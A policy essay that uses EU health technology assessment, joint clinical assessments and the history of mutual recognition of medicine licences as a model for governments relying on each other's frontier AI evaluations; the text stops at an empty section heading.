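# Joint cross-border technology assessments as a model for mutually recognized AI evaluations

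## Assessment, appraisal and ways of relying on another authority's work

Developers of advanced AI models usually release a model in many countries at about the same time, and each country's government may want to test it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, counts eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, that have followed the UK and the US's 2023 example and created a public body for such testing. If each body writes its own tests, the developer repeats much the same process many times, and governments cannot easily compare the results. The essay argues that standardised evaluations would reduce both problems, even where one jurisdiction requires testing and another leaves it voluntary, but it does not estimate by how much.

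European health authorities face a similar problem with new medicines. A company sells one drug across the continent based on one set of clinical trials, and every national health system needs to judge how good that evidence is. Since January 2025, EU member states have reviewed the clinical evidence on certain new medicines together, but each state still decides for itself how much a medicine is worth and whether to pay for it. Considering whether AI testing could work the same way requires some vocabulary from both fields.

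### Frontier AI evaluations

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most capable AI models can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A capability test gives the model hard tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and records how many it completes. A behaviour test examines what the model does when it has some latitude, for instance whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools on a user's behalf) leaks private data it handles. In a safeguard test, evaluators act as attackers and try to extract help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, so a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. Developers run such tests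 on their own models, and so do academic groups, specialist firms and government AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US centre has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the *five-step roadmap*. Jurisdictions differ in what they allow a government to do with a result.

### Health technology assessment and the licence to sell

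Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic review of what a medicine, device or procedure adds compared with existing care, done to inform decisions on its use and funding. It is separate from marketing authorisation, the licence to sell. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency first checks a new medicine for safety, quality and efficacy, and pricing and reimbursement negotiations follow at national level, as *An introduction to health technology assessment and health economic evaluation* explains. A drug that works and is reasonably safe may get a licence even if an older, cheaper drug works just as well, but it can then do badly in HTA, which compares the two.

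HTA covers a good deal of ground. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the law behind the joint reviews, lists nine domains. Four are clinical: the health problem and its current treatment, the technical characteristics of the new product, its relative safety and its relative effectiveness. The other five are economic, ethical, organisational, social and legal. Only the clinical four go into a joint review. Johns, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *EU Joint Clinical Assessment*, give the usual reason. Clinical data travel fairly well between countries, while an economic analysis is full of local numbers: unit costs, the way hospitals manage the disease, how common it is, and how the local population values different states of health. (All four authors work for AstraZeneca, but the point is not controversial.)

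### Assessment and appraisal

Assessment is the review of evidence, covering what researchers studied, what they found and how certain the findings are. Appraisal is an authority's judgement of what that evidence is worth for its own population and what should follow from it. However, Gsteiger, Bucher and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal*, compared eleven published sets of definitions and found no accepted pair, with appraisal much the vaguer term.

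*Using health technology assessment to assess the value of new medicines* (Angelis, Lange and Kanavos, 2017) divides national systems into those that base appraisal on economic evaluation and those that base it on comparative clinical benefit. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu), which treats advanced tumours with low levels of the protein HER2, has been appraised by one system of each kind. In the main trial, DESTINY-Breast04, patients on the drug survived 6.1 months longer than patients on chemotherapy, according to OncLive's *T-DXd Fails to Receive Recommendation From NICE for HER2-Low Breast Cancer Treatment*. The hazard ratio for death was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.86), which means that at any given moment the risk of dying was about 31% lower on the drug. These findings are all assessment, and they do not determine whether six months is a large gain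 or what a health service should pay for it.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) answers that with a ratio of added cost to added health:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness ratio} = \frac{\text{cost}_{\text{new}} - \text{cost}_{\text{old}}}{\text{QALYs}_{\text{new}} - \text{QALYs}_{\text{old}}}$$

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by the patient's state of health during it. If a drug adds half a QALY and costs £40,000 more than the older treatment, the ratio is £80,000 per QALY. If the extra cost fell to £10,000, the ratio would fall to £20,000 per QALY with no change in the clinical evidence.

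In 2024 NICE accepted that trastuzumab deruxtecan lengthens life. It gave extra weight to the severity of the disease and allowed for benefits that its cost-effectiveness calculation misses. It still turned the drug down, because the most likely estimate of the drug's cost for the health gained was above the range it considers an acceptable use of public money. NICE said it could reconsider, potentially within weeks, if the two companies behind the drug lowered their price enough.

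German authorities instead grade the added benefit of a new drug and use the grade as a basis for price negotiations, according to *European health technology assessment* by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), the country's HTA agency. For the same drug and disease, IQWiG found a hint of considerable added benefit in patients whose cancer had spread to internal organs and a hint of major added benefit in the other patients. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) makes the decision, and it adopted its *Resolution of the Federal Joint Committee on an Amendment* on 20 July 2023. The two countries' outcomes differ because IQWiG assessed only how much patients benefited, while NICE also assessed whether the benefit justified the price. The German bodies used an earlier cut of the trial data than the one quoted above, but that does not explain the different outcomes.

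England has since changed its decision, and NICE recommended Enhertu in September 2026, according to Dowdall's *Breast cancer drug Enhertu recommended for NHS use* (2026). *NHS approves Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer in England* (2026), on the news aggregator One News Page, attributes the change to a pricing deal with ministers. Patients in Scotland had been able to get the drug for almost three years by then, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026), so appraisals can differ even within one state.

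Appraisals also diverge between countries that both grade benefit. *The PICO Puzzle* (Eberle, Hagemann and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of 191 decisions in France and Germany in which the two countries' ratings of added value agreed only half the time. This probably overstates how much the countries' values differ, because the German scale has six categories and the French one five, and some of the disagreement may come from comparing new drugs with different existing ones.

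In AI testing, the equivalent distinction would be between a finding and a response to it. An institute makes an assessment when it reports how many hacking tasks a model completed, with which tools and after how many attempts. If a ministry then concludes that the model is too dangerous for general release, that conclusion is an appraisal.

The line between assessment and appraisal is harder to hold than these examples suggest. IQWiG calls its document an assessment, yet "considerable" and "major" are judgements of worth. A joint report under the European Union regulation has to leave such words out. It may give effect sizes, confidence intervals and the weaknesses of the evidence, but it may not rank health outcomes or draw a conclusion on overall benefit. Scientific judgements are also disputed. Often no trial has compared two drugs directly, so analysts estimate the difference through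 a third treatment that both drugs' trials share. EU guidance leaves each member state to decide whether such an indirect comparison is valid. Gsteiger and colleagues object that validity is a scientific question the EU should settle once, because otherwise one country will reject an analysis on which another bases a major decision. Two of the four authors work for Roche and AstraZeneca, which would save effort under their proposal, but the objection seems right to the extent that validity does not depend on where the patients live.

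A deeper objection is that values enter before the analysis begins. *Advanced therapy medicinal products*, a paper on ethics in HTA, points out that the choice of endpoints and comparators itself raises ethical questions, and that a clean split between facts and values is philosophically difficult to defend. In practice, each HTA authority states its question first, in a fixed form, so that the values that shaped it are at least visible.

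### Stating the question: PICO

The fixed form is PICO, a clinical question stated as population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For the drug above, one such question would be:

- Population: adults with inoperable or metastatic HER2-low breast cancer who have already had chemotherapy for metastatic disease, or whose cancer came back during or within six months of chemotherapy after surgery
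- Intervention: trastuzumab deruxtecan
- Comparator: a chemotherapy drug that the patient's doctor chooses
- Outcomes: survival, time until the cancer grows, quality of life and side effects

Do these patients live longer and better on the new drug than on the chemotherapy they would otherwise get, and what harm does the drug do them?

The comparator tends to cause the trouble. In DESTINY-Breast04, the comparison group had 184 patients, of whom 52% took eribulin, 21% capecitabine and 9% gemcitabine, while the rest took one of two forms of paclitaxel. The independent group that reviewed the evidence for NICE doubted that this matched English practice. Doctors in England do not give gemcitabine alone, NICE recommends eribulin only at a later stage of treatment, and the trial left out anthracyclines and carboplatin, which English patients might well receive. The committee decided it could still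 use the trial. But the trial had shown that the new drug was better than a particular mix of chemotherapies, and the mix in another country would be different again.

Some of these differences come from formal rules. Eberle and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises drug companies, reviewed the published requirements of European HTA bodies. Sweden and the Netherlands ask for the most cost-effective existing option as the comparator. Norway and Belgium ask for the treatment that the new one is most likely to replace. In Slovakia, the comparator must be reimbursed by the national system and account for at least 20% of clinical practice. An EU joint clinical assessment therefore starts by collecting every state's questions into a single list, the assessment scope.

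### A ladder of reliance

Authorities use each other's work because expertise is scarce, and a regulator that does not repeat a foreign review can spend the time on work nobody else will do for it, such as monitoring its own market. This is the core argument of WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a consultation draft. Wong (2025), in slides for a workshop in Vietnam, adapts a WHO scale of reliance that runs from fully independent decisions, through shared work and shortened reviews, to recognition of another authority's decision. For test evidence, it helps to divide this scale into five steps and ask what an authority gives up at each.

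At the lowest step, authorities tell one another what they are testing and what they have found. The sender loses some control over confidential material, while the recipient gives up nothing. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) advises regulators to share only what the other side needs for its decision, and warns that they may have to ask the manufacturer's permission.

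Authorities that agree to use the same methods can no longer design a test around their own concerns, but each still runs the test and interprets the results itself. IMDRF rightly distinguishes this from reliance itself, because two regulators with identical methods can still duplicate all of each other's work.

An authority that accepts another body's test data gives up control over how the test is run. It can still analyse the data itself, but it has to trust that the other body did the work competently and left nothing out. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, several regulators can use a single audit of a manufacturer. They have in effect moved their scrutiny from the factory to the auditor, because they jointly decide which auditing organisations to recognise and reassess each one every year.

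At the fourth step, an authority accepts another body's evidence report, including its judgements about which studies count, how to treat the gaps and how sure to be, but still does the appraisal itself. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority shortens its review of a medical device when a regulator it trusts has already approved the product, though it can ask for more information and makes the final decision itself. Brazil's regulator does much the same, provided the device is essentially identical to the one the foreign authority approved. EU joint clinical assessments are a loose form of this step. Member states must give the joint report due consideration, which means they must take it into account but are not bound by its conclusions, and they may add their own clinical analyses.

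At the highest level of reliance, an authority accepts another authority's decision. It gives up its own appraisal as well as the assessment, and so adopts the other authority's tolerance for risk. Britain, for example, accepts some Australian certificates for medical devices without further review. IMDRF advises that such recognition should rest on evidence that meeting the other authority's requirements is sufficient to meet one's own. This evidence matters because when a product fails, the public will complain to its own regulator, whoever made the decision.

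Two terms apply to more than one step of the ladder. Reliance means using another authority's work as an input while keeping the right to reach a different decision. Mutual recognition is an arrangement under which authorities accept each other's decisions, certificates or test results as if they were their own, so it can operate at the third step as well as the fifth. IMDRF defines reliance more broadly and treats recognition as one type of it. An authority can also be on different steps for different kinds of work. The playbook gives the example of a regulator that wanted to recognise both foreign audits and foreign reviews of technical files, but found that its law allowed only the audits. It started by recognising the audits, and used the foreign file reviews to shorten its own while it worked on changing the law.

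## Mutual recognition of medicine approvals in Europe

European governments have tried since 1975 to accept each other's licences to sell medicines, which would put them on the highest step of the ladder. These attempts did not cover funding. Recognition hardly worked for the first two decades, although specialist agencies judge the same kind of file against nearly the same legal criteria, which should have made it easier here than anywhere else.

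### The procedures of 1975 and 1983

Since 1965, Community law has barred companies from selling a medicine in a member state without an official licence. The law was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. By 1975 the Community had nine members, so a company needed nine licences to sell a drug in all of them. Two directives that year were meant to reduce this repetition. One set common standards for the tests companies had to submit. The other created a committee of national representatives, the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, and a route for extending a licence. According to the European Commission's *The Rules Governing Medicaments in the European Community* (1978), a company with a licence in one state could apply through the committee to extend it to at least five others. The route was therefore open only to companies that wanted to sell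 in at least six of the nine states. If a state objected, the committee gave a non-binding opinion.

Companies made little use of this route. The European Commission's *Report on the Approximation of the Laws Relating to Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1980) counted eight applications in nearly four years. Drug companies complained that the entry conditions were too strict and that they had no chance to be heard, and they wanted mutual recognition instead. Consumer representatives opposed mutual recognition and hoped the committee would grow into a European registration office. The Commission rejected a central agency as too expensive, since it would need scientists, a large staff and perhaps laboratories while the national agencies continued to operate. It proposed that a medicine licensed in one member state under the harmonised rules should in principle be allowed in all the others.

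The revision that member states adopted in 1983 did not achieve this. It cut the minimum number of additional states from five to two, but the committee's opinions remained advisory. According to *The Interplay of Global Standards and EU Pharmaceutical Regulation*, companies filed 41 applications in the eight years of the original procedure. Under the revised procedure, every application met an objection from a receiving state and went to the committee.

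### A central agency and binding arbitration

In 1993 the member states accepted the central agency that the Commission had thought too expensive, but only for some drugs. *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness* (Feick, 2002) describes the two procedures that started in 1995. In the centralised procedure, experts from the national agencies assess a drug together in a committee of the new European agency. The Commission then issues one licence for the whole EU, which no single state can veto. This route was compulsory for biotechnology drugs and optional for other innovative ones.

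Most other drugs went through a new mutual recognition procedure, which became compulsory in 1998 for any drug that a company wanted to sell in more than one state. One state licensed the drug, and the others had to recognise that licence unless they had serious public health concerns. If the states could not agree, the European agency's committee could arbitrate, and the outcome bound every state in which the company had applied.

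Only ten of the 1,676 mutual recognition procedures that companies started from 1995 to 2001 went to arbitration. States still disagreed often, but a company could end a dispute by withdrawing its application from the state that objected. In 2000, companies withdrew applications from at least one state in 30.5% of completed procedures, down from 46% in the first three years.

Withdrawal was usually the sensible choice. Suppose a company is applying in eight equally valuable markets and one state objects. If the company withdraws there, it keeps seven markets. If it goes to arbitration, it gets all eight with probability $p$ and may lose all of them otherwise, so arbitration pays only when

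$$8p > 7, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.875.$$

The company would need a seven-in-eight chance of winning even if the delay cost it nothing. Feick found that lost selling time was a main reason to withdraw. A company might also be reluctant to antagonise an agency it would need again.

### Today's procedure

A directive of the European Union (2004) reformed the system. The procedure now runs as follows:

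1. The company chooses a reference member state, whose agency does the main assessment. If the drug already has a licence somewhere in the EU, the company uses the mutual recognition procedure. If it has none, the company applies in all its chosen states at once, under what the law calls the decentralised procedure.
2. The reference agency sends the other states its assessment report, the labelling, the package leaflet and the summary of product characteristics, which is the official text for doctors on uses, doses and warnings.
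3. The other states have 90 days to approve these documents. They may refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", which means a significant probability that a serious hazard from the drug, in its proposed use, will affect public health.
4. If the disagreement persists, it goes to a coordination group of all the member states, which has 60 days to reach a consensus.
5. If the group fails, the European agency's committee gives an opinion, and the Commission issues a binding decision.
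6. Once the states agree, each has 30 days to issue its own national licence on the common terms.

The decentralised procedure lets states argue over a draft before a licence is issued, which dealt with a weakness Feick had described in the 1995 rules. Under those rules, other states could object only after the reference state had issued its licence, so a compromise meant reopening a decision that was legally in force.

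The reform also reduced the delay caused by arbitration. Under *Placing on the Market* (2007), the part of the EU medicines code that covers licensing, states that accept the assessment can license the drug without waiting for arbitration to finish. Withdrawal has become less useful as a way to avoid arbitration, at least for changes to existing licences. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* explains that once a state has raised a serious risk, withdrawing the proposed change in some states does not stop the discussion.

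A company must seek recognition again in each new group of states. It can reuse its existing licence, but according to guidance from HALMED, the Croatian medicines agency, this is a new procedure in which those states can raise their own objections.

### How often states object, and to what

*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) provides the fullest count, covering all 10,392 procedures that finished between 2006 and 2013. States referred 377 of these (3.6%) to the coordination group, which settled 272. The other 105 went on to the agency's committee. Of the 377 disputed applications, 307 led to a licence and 70 ended in refusal or withdrawal.

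| Ground of the objection | Referrals | Ended without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing drug | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Balance of benefit and risk | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Manufacturing quality and packaging | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Product information and procedure | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Several of these together | 88 | 15 (17%) |
| All | 377 | 70 (19%) |

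Equivalence comes up so often because 78% of all procedures were for generics, which are copies of existing drugs. The maker of a generic normally shows that its product delivers the same substance into the body in about the same amount and at about the same speed, rather than repeating the original trials.

Some of these objections are hard to reconcile with the legal test. Thirty of the referrals concerned only the wording of the product information, and just one of those ended without a licence. A wrong dose or a missing warning may hurt someone, but probably not all thirty involved a serious hazard. All 19 referrals based on safety concerns alone ended with a licence.

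Referrals fell from 14.5% of procedures in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Part of the fall came from the switch to the decentralised procedure, which had a referral rate of 1.8% over the whole period, compared with 8.6% under mutual recognition. Referrals must also have become rarer within at least one of the procedures, because if both rates had stayed constant, the 2006 figure could not have exceeded 8.6%. Ebbers and colleagues think that companies and agencies learned what others would accept, but also that companies began to withdraw weak applications earlier and choose their target states more carefully.

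### Why recognition failed

Legal differences explain little of the failure of mutual recognition, since the states had already harmonised most of the relevant law. *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change* (Feick, 2005) attributes the refusals to the discretion that regulators keep even under common rules. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they used that discretion to reject each other's approvals.

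Differences in how much risk agencies accept were probably not the main problem. If they had been, assessors from the same agencies should also have clashed in the centralised procedure, where they had to reach a joint view. But the committee reached 107 of its 123 positive opinions by consensus in 1995–1999. This sample favours agreement, because the drugs were new and companies often withdrew when they expected to lose. Still, only 18 of the 377 later referrals rested solely on the claim that a drug's risks outweighed its benefits, and I would expect more if different attitudes to risk were the main problem.

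Differences in medical practice fit the early evidence better. Feick reports the findings of a study by national agencies of the procedures that finished between April and September 2000. More than half of the withdrawals followed disagreements over the summary of product characteristics, almost half involved generics, and almost half took place in France. Older drugs often had different official texts in different countries, so a generic could match the original in one state and not in another. The French agency refused to accept different texts for what was essentially the same medicine. It seems this was partly because French pharmacists could substitute a generic for a brand, which is impractical if the two list different uses and warnings. A public health objection could therefore also protect a national rule on dispensing. Such disputes mattered less later, judging by the 30 referrals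 over wording in eight years.

Distrust of other agencies' work is harder to test. Feick points out that a state could object only if it found a serious concern, and that finding one required a detailed review of the file, which recognition was supposed to make unnecessary. Closer review also gave the state more to disagree with. However, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the UK and Sweden were the reference states for 78% of referrals, somewhat above their 69% share of existing licences. If states mainly distrusted small or inexperienced agencies, referrals should have clustered on drugs that those agencies had assessed.

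The outcomes of those referrals varied widely. Of the 54 disputed applications that Denmark had assessed, 29 ended without a licence, compared with none of Sweden's 37. Companies choose the reference state and the mix of drugs differs between agencies, so this does not show that Danish assessors were worse. Companies seem to have cared about an agency's reputation from the start. In an early survey covered by The Pharma Letter's *Industry Experience With New EU Procedures*, they had chosen only France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK from 15 candidate reference states, possibly for their competence and speed.

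The main explanation for the objections is that agencies risked little by objecting. Before 1995 no one could overrule an agency that objected, and under the 1983 procedure there was an objection every time. From 1995 an objecting agency could in theory lose at arbitration, but it avoided this when companies withdrew their applications. In a survey that Feick cites, 12 of 15 agencies were satisfied with mutual recognition, while 29 of 52 companies were not. After the 2004 reform made disputes harder to avoid, referrals to arbitration started high and then fell steeply, as one would expect if agencies became more selective about objecting. The timing does not prove that they did, because the Commission also published guidance in 2006 on what counts as a serious risk, and companies were learning too. An agency that loses at arbitration today still faces no penalty beyond having to license the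 drug.

### Objections that caught real defects

Sometimes the objecting state was right, so an objection is not always a failure of recognition. A third of the disputes over study design or equivalence ended without a licence. In many of the equivalence cases, the generic's results fell outside the preset limits even though the study was well designed. Of the 105 disputes that reached the European agency's committee, 37 ended in refusal. Ebbers and colleagues therefore warn against treating a refusal as a breakdown of the procedure, since it may have kept a substandard product from patients.

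Objections may also have improved the terms on which some of the 307 disputed drugs were licensed, for example by narrowing their approved uses, but the study did not track this. On the other hand, some of the 70 failures may have been good drugs that companies withdrew for commercial reasons.

The 70 failures were only 0.7% of all procedures, but the prospect of an objection probably stopped more applications than that. Ebbers and colleagues also surveyed companies about 208 procedures and found that the companies had withdrawn 14 of them (7%) in every state before any referral. Only 16 of the 58 companies invited took part, the generics association declined, and most withdrawals were reportedly for reasons other than safety. Even if only a quarter of these early withdrawals involved a real defect, their rate would be more than twice the rate of failure after referral.

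## Voluntary joint assessments in Europe and the dispute over making them binding

Licensing agencies had a legal duty to recognise each other's approvals, but the national bodies that carry out health technology assessment (HTA) had no comparable duty until 2025. Before then, they shared work voluntarily, mostly through the European Network for Health Technology Assessment (EUnetHTA). The network began in 2006 and brought together public HTA agencies, research institutes and health ministries, partly with EU money. Agencies could use its joint reviews of clinical evidence, which would be the fourth step on the ladder of reliance, or ignore them.

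### What EUnetHTA produced

*Building a model of health technology assessment cooperation* (Garrett, Imaz-Iglesia and Willemsen, 2022) reports that the network grew from 35 agencies in its first project (2006–2008) to 81 in its last phase. After the first project, the EU co-funded three rounds of work called joint actions. The first, from 2010, focused mainly on exchanging information. The second (2012–2015) tested whether agencies could write reports together, and the third (June 2016 to June 2021) tried to make this routine. A 2011 EU directive on cross-border healthcare gave the network a legal basis but left participation voluntary.

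The network's first major product was the HTA Core Model. *European Collaboration in Health Technology Assessment (HTA)* (Erdös, Ettinger and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts: a standard set of questions, guidance on how to answer them, and a common format that pairs each question with its answer. Assessors turn each generic question into one about the product they are assessing. The format lets an agency in another country find the evidence on side effects, for example, without reading the whole report. The full model covers all nine HTA domains, but the joint reports, known as relative effectiveness assessments, covered only the four clinical ones and made no recommendation on funding.

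EUnetHTA also ran a database in which agencies listed their planned and ongoing projects. About one project in ten was similar or identical to another. In an evaluation at the end of the first joint action, 75% of the partners who replied found the database useful, but only 17% thought that collaboration had made work more efficient, and they reported just two direct reductions in duplicate work. But some agencies began to hold back an assessment when they saw that another agency was already working on the same topic, which saves effort without a joint report.

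A joint report on a medicine could begin only after the company voluntarily submitted a dossier of evidence. One agency then wrote the report with a co-author from another, and further agencies reviewed it. The team set out the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO) in a project plan, took advice from clinicians and often from patients, and usually let the company check the draft for factual errors. *EUnetHTA relative effectiveness assessments* (Willemsen, Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) counts 43 reports in the third joint action, 16 on medicines and 27 on other technologies such as medical devices and surgical procedures.

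That is a small output for 81 agencies over five years. One reason is that companies were less willing to submit a medicine if they expected few agencies to use the report. Lydia Makaroff, the director of the European Cancer Patient Coalition, told Cancer World (2018) that the joint assessments were very good but that low uptake made it hard for industry to take part. With few reports to use, agencies had little reason to adapt their procedures.

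### How much national agencies used the reports

After each report, EUnetHTA asked its partners in an online survey whether and how they had used it. The results are therefore self-reported, and about a third of the agencies did not reply to the early surveys on devices. The survey counted a report as used if an agency drew on it in its own assessment or substituted it for that assessment, but also if the agency only circulated it to raise awareness.

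The first results covered five reports from the third joint action. Agencies reported using them 46 times, according to ScHARR's *EUnetHTA Implementation* (2018), a blog post by health economists at the University of Sheffield. Of these uses, 28 (61%) supported or replaced national procedures, and the other 18 only spread awareness. Erdös and colleagues, apparently drawing on the same survey, count 25 uses for devices, 44% of which supported or replaced national procedures. If the survey is the same, the other 21 uses concerned medicines, and 17 of those (81%) supported or replaced national procedures.

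*Implementation of Joint Assessments* (Garrett, 2020) provides the best comparison over time. Garrett works at NICE, which ran the survey for the network. Data available by June 2020 covered 27 reports from the third joint action and 298 uses of them, half in national assessment procedures.

| | Second joint action | Third joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Countries using reports on medicines | 15 | 19 |
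| Median uses of a medicine report in national procedures (range) | 6.5 (1–13) | 14.5 (6–19) |
| Countries using reports on other technologies | 13 | 17 |
| Median uses of such a report in national procedures (range) | 6.5 (5–13) | 4 (2–11) |

The medians for the third joint action include only reports that had been out for more than six months. The older reports had had much more time to be used, so the increase for medicines is probably real, while some of the fall for devices may disappear with time. A later count in EUnetHTA's *National Uptake and Case Studies*, which includes uses that only spread awareness, also suggests that reports gain uses over time. The first three medicine reports had 17 to 22 uses each, and none of the later ones had more than 12.

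The number of agencies that used a joint report does not measure how much work they avoided. Willemsen and colleagues write that reports on medicines were more likely to support national work, whereas reports on other technologies replaced it in most cases. According to Erdös and colleagues, agencies that reused a report saved about four months of staff time on average, and most only had to translate it. If all four users of the median device report had replaced their own assessment with it, they would have saved about 16 months in total, minus the extra effort of writing the report jointly. The median medicine report had more than three times as many users, but it may have saved less work if most of them still did their own assessment.

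### Why agencies did not use them

Timing was the clearest problem and the easiest to fix. The second joint action's pilot reports on medicines came out too late for national assessments, according to *Learnings from the first three EUnetHTA Joint Action 3 assessments*, a study commissioned by EFPIA, the European drug industry's association. In the third joint action, EUnetHTA aimed to publish each report soon after the medicine was licensed, and Garrett attributes the increase in the reports' use mainly to better timing and greater relevance. Devices have no equivalent date because they reach national health systems at different times. An agency could be asked for an assessment while the joint report was still in progress, or after it was out of date.

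Language and format were also obstacles, because national procedures often required reports to be in the local language and follow a particular structure. These obstacles were probably minor, since most agencies that reused a report had to change little in it. But agencies that would have had to change more may have given up on reusing one.

Disagreement about comparators and outcomes is harder to fix. EUnetHTA sent its partners a draft PICO for each of 13 medicines, and an average of 15 agencies responded. Agreement averaged 88% on the intervention and 75% on the population, but only 59% on the comparators and 54% on the outcomes. The teams revised their questions after these surveys, but a joint report could still omit something one country needed. For siponimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, German assessors treated patients without relapses as a separate group and compared the drug with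 best supportive care. The joint report did not assess the available data on that comparison, so it could not have replaced the German report.

National law seems to have mattered less than national procedure. DG SANTE's *Proposal for a Regulation on HTA* (2018), a set of slides from the European Commission's health department, lists differences in both as a shortcoming of the voluntary system. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) acknowledges that most of the detailed rules on HTA are in the agencies' own administrative provisions. Such provisions are usually easier to change than legislation. *Preparing for the EU HTA Regulation* (Willemsen, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch HTA body later found it could work with binding EU rules without any change to Dutch law.

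Agencies distrusted particular methods more than each other. *Strengthening of the EU cooperation on HTA*, a 2017 slide presentation by Hanslik, lists trust between HTA bodies among the network's achievements and differences in national methodologies among its shortcomings. Such differences can change a finding. When German assessors evaluated the lymphoma drug polatuzumab, they adjusted the data on side effects because the trial had observed its two groups of patients for different lengths of time. They found that the drug did worse on some measures, including side effects that led patients to stop treatment. The joint report made no such adjustment and found no difference in safety.

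Some of the trouble came from running the network as a series of projects. Garrett and colleagues report that staff left towards the end of each joint action as their contracts expired, and that all work had to finish by the same date. Because participation was voluntary, the network also sometimes struggled to assemble a team for a report it had prioritized.

### Beneluxa and the Nordic group

Some countries went further in smaller groups, such as the Beneluxa Initiative, which was founded in 2015 and consists of Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland. It covers economic as well as clinical assessment, and its members can also negotiate prices together. A company submits one file in English to all participating countries. Vreman, van Hoof and colleagues (2023), in *The Beneluxa Initiative domain task force health technology assessment*, stress that a joint Beneluxa assessment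 automatically counts as a national one. A country therefore commits to the result when it joins an assessment, which largely removes the problem of joint assessments going unused.

Vreman and colleagues, most of whom work for the agencies involved, also tested how often the members had agreed when they worked separately. They took national assessments from 2016 to 2020 and classified each conclusion as higher, equal or lower benefit than existing treatment. Belgium and the Netherlands matched in 48 of 78 cases (62%), Belgium and Ireland in 46 of 64 (72%), and Ireland and the Netherlands in 29 of 39 (74%). Only three comparisons had one country finding a higher benefit and the other a lower one. These rates are higher than the 50% agreement between France and Germany, partly because three categories are easier to agree on than five or six.

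All three countries had assessed 32 drug uses in common and reached different conclusions on seven. In one case, a country had used a different comparator. In the other six, the agencies had worked from the same main studies but weighed the data and their uncertainties differently, usually because the evidence was thin or contradictory. So in most of these seven cases, a shared evidence report would have saved work but not made the conclusions more alike.

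Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden have a similar arrangement, the Joint Nordic HTA Bodies (Merész, Dankó and Molnár, 2025, *Public Health Decision-Maker Perspective on Joint Clinical Assessments*). Small countries have a particular reason to form such groups because they have fewer assessors and gain bargaining power over expensive drugs by buying together, as *Reinforcing Collaboration and Harmonization* explains. To bargain jointly, though, they must agree on what price they would accept as well as share evidence. Such groups can operate alongside the EU system, and the Beneluxa Initiative's *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports* (2026) welcomes that system's first results.

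### The proposal to make joint reports binding

In January 2018 the European Commission proposed to replace the voluntary network with a permanent system. Two national agencies would write each joint clinical assessment, and a coordination group of all the member states would approve it, by simple majority if they could not reach a consensus. Once the Commission had checked that the report met the requirements of the law, Article 8 would have imposed two duties on every state:

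- It could not carry out a clinical assessment of its own. This ban would have applied from the moment the joint assessment started.
- It had to apply the joint report in any national HTA of the product.

States would have kept a good deal of freedom. They would not have had to carry out HTAs, and those that did could still have assessed costs and ethics, drawn their own conclusions on added value, and decided on price and funding. They could have stayed out of the joint assessments for the first three years. A safeguard clause would also have let a state depart from the common methods on public health grounds specific to that state, provided it justified this to the Commission. But a state could have been outvoted on the clinical findings. Once the system was fully in force, 15 of the EU's then 28 members could have approved a report against the wishes of the other 13, which would have had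 to apply it and could not have written their own.

The Commission mainly argued that the voluntary approach had not stopped duplication. Several agencies still assessed the same product at about the same time, and companies faced different demands for data in each country. This argument had some merit, since agencies had been cooperating in EUnetHTA for more than a decade. However, in January 2018 the Commission had little evidence beyond the second joint action. EUnetHTA had only just completed the first three medicine reports of the third joint action, and later surveys showed that use of such reports had risen sharply while it was still voluntary. Even so, those reports mostly supported national assessments rather than replacing them, so much of the duplication probably remained.

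Supporters of binding use also had a more general argument. A joint report takes more coordination than a national one, which is worthwhile only if enough agencies then drop their own assessments. Without assurance that they will, agencies have less reason to volunteer as authors and companies have less reason to submit dossiers. A binding rule would have given both that assurance. Patient groups supported such a rule. The European Cancer Patient Coalition saw mandatory use as the only way to get the best treatments to patients everywhere without needless delay, and the European Patients' Forum thought it was time for states to commit themselves after ten years of cooperation. Drug companies also wanted harmonised clinical assessments at launch, as long as economic assessments stayed national.

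Before the proposal was published, the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, sent back the impact assessment for the proposal in October 2017. The Board questioned the need for mandatory uptake and wanted the Commission to consider intermediate options, according to EU Monitor. It approved a revised version with reservations in December, and the Commission kept uptake mandatory.

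### The objections

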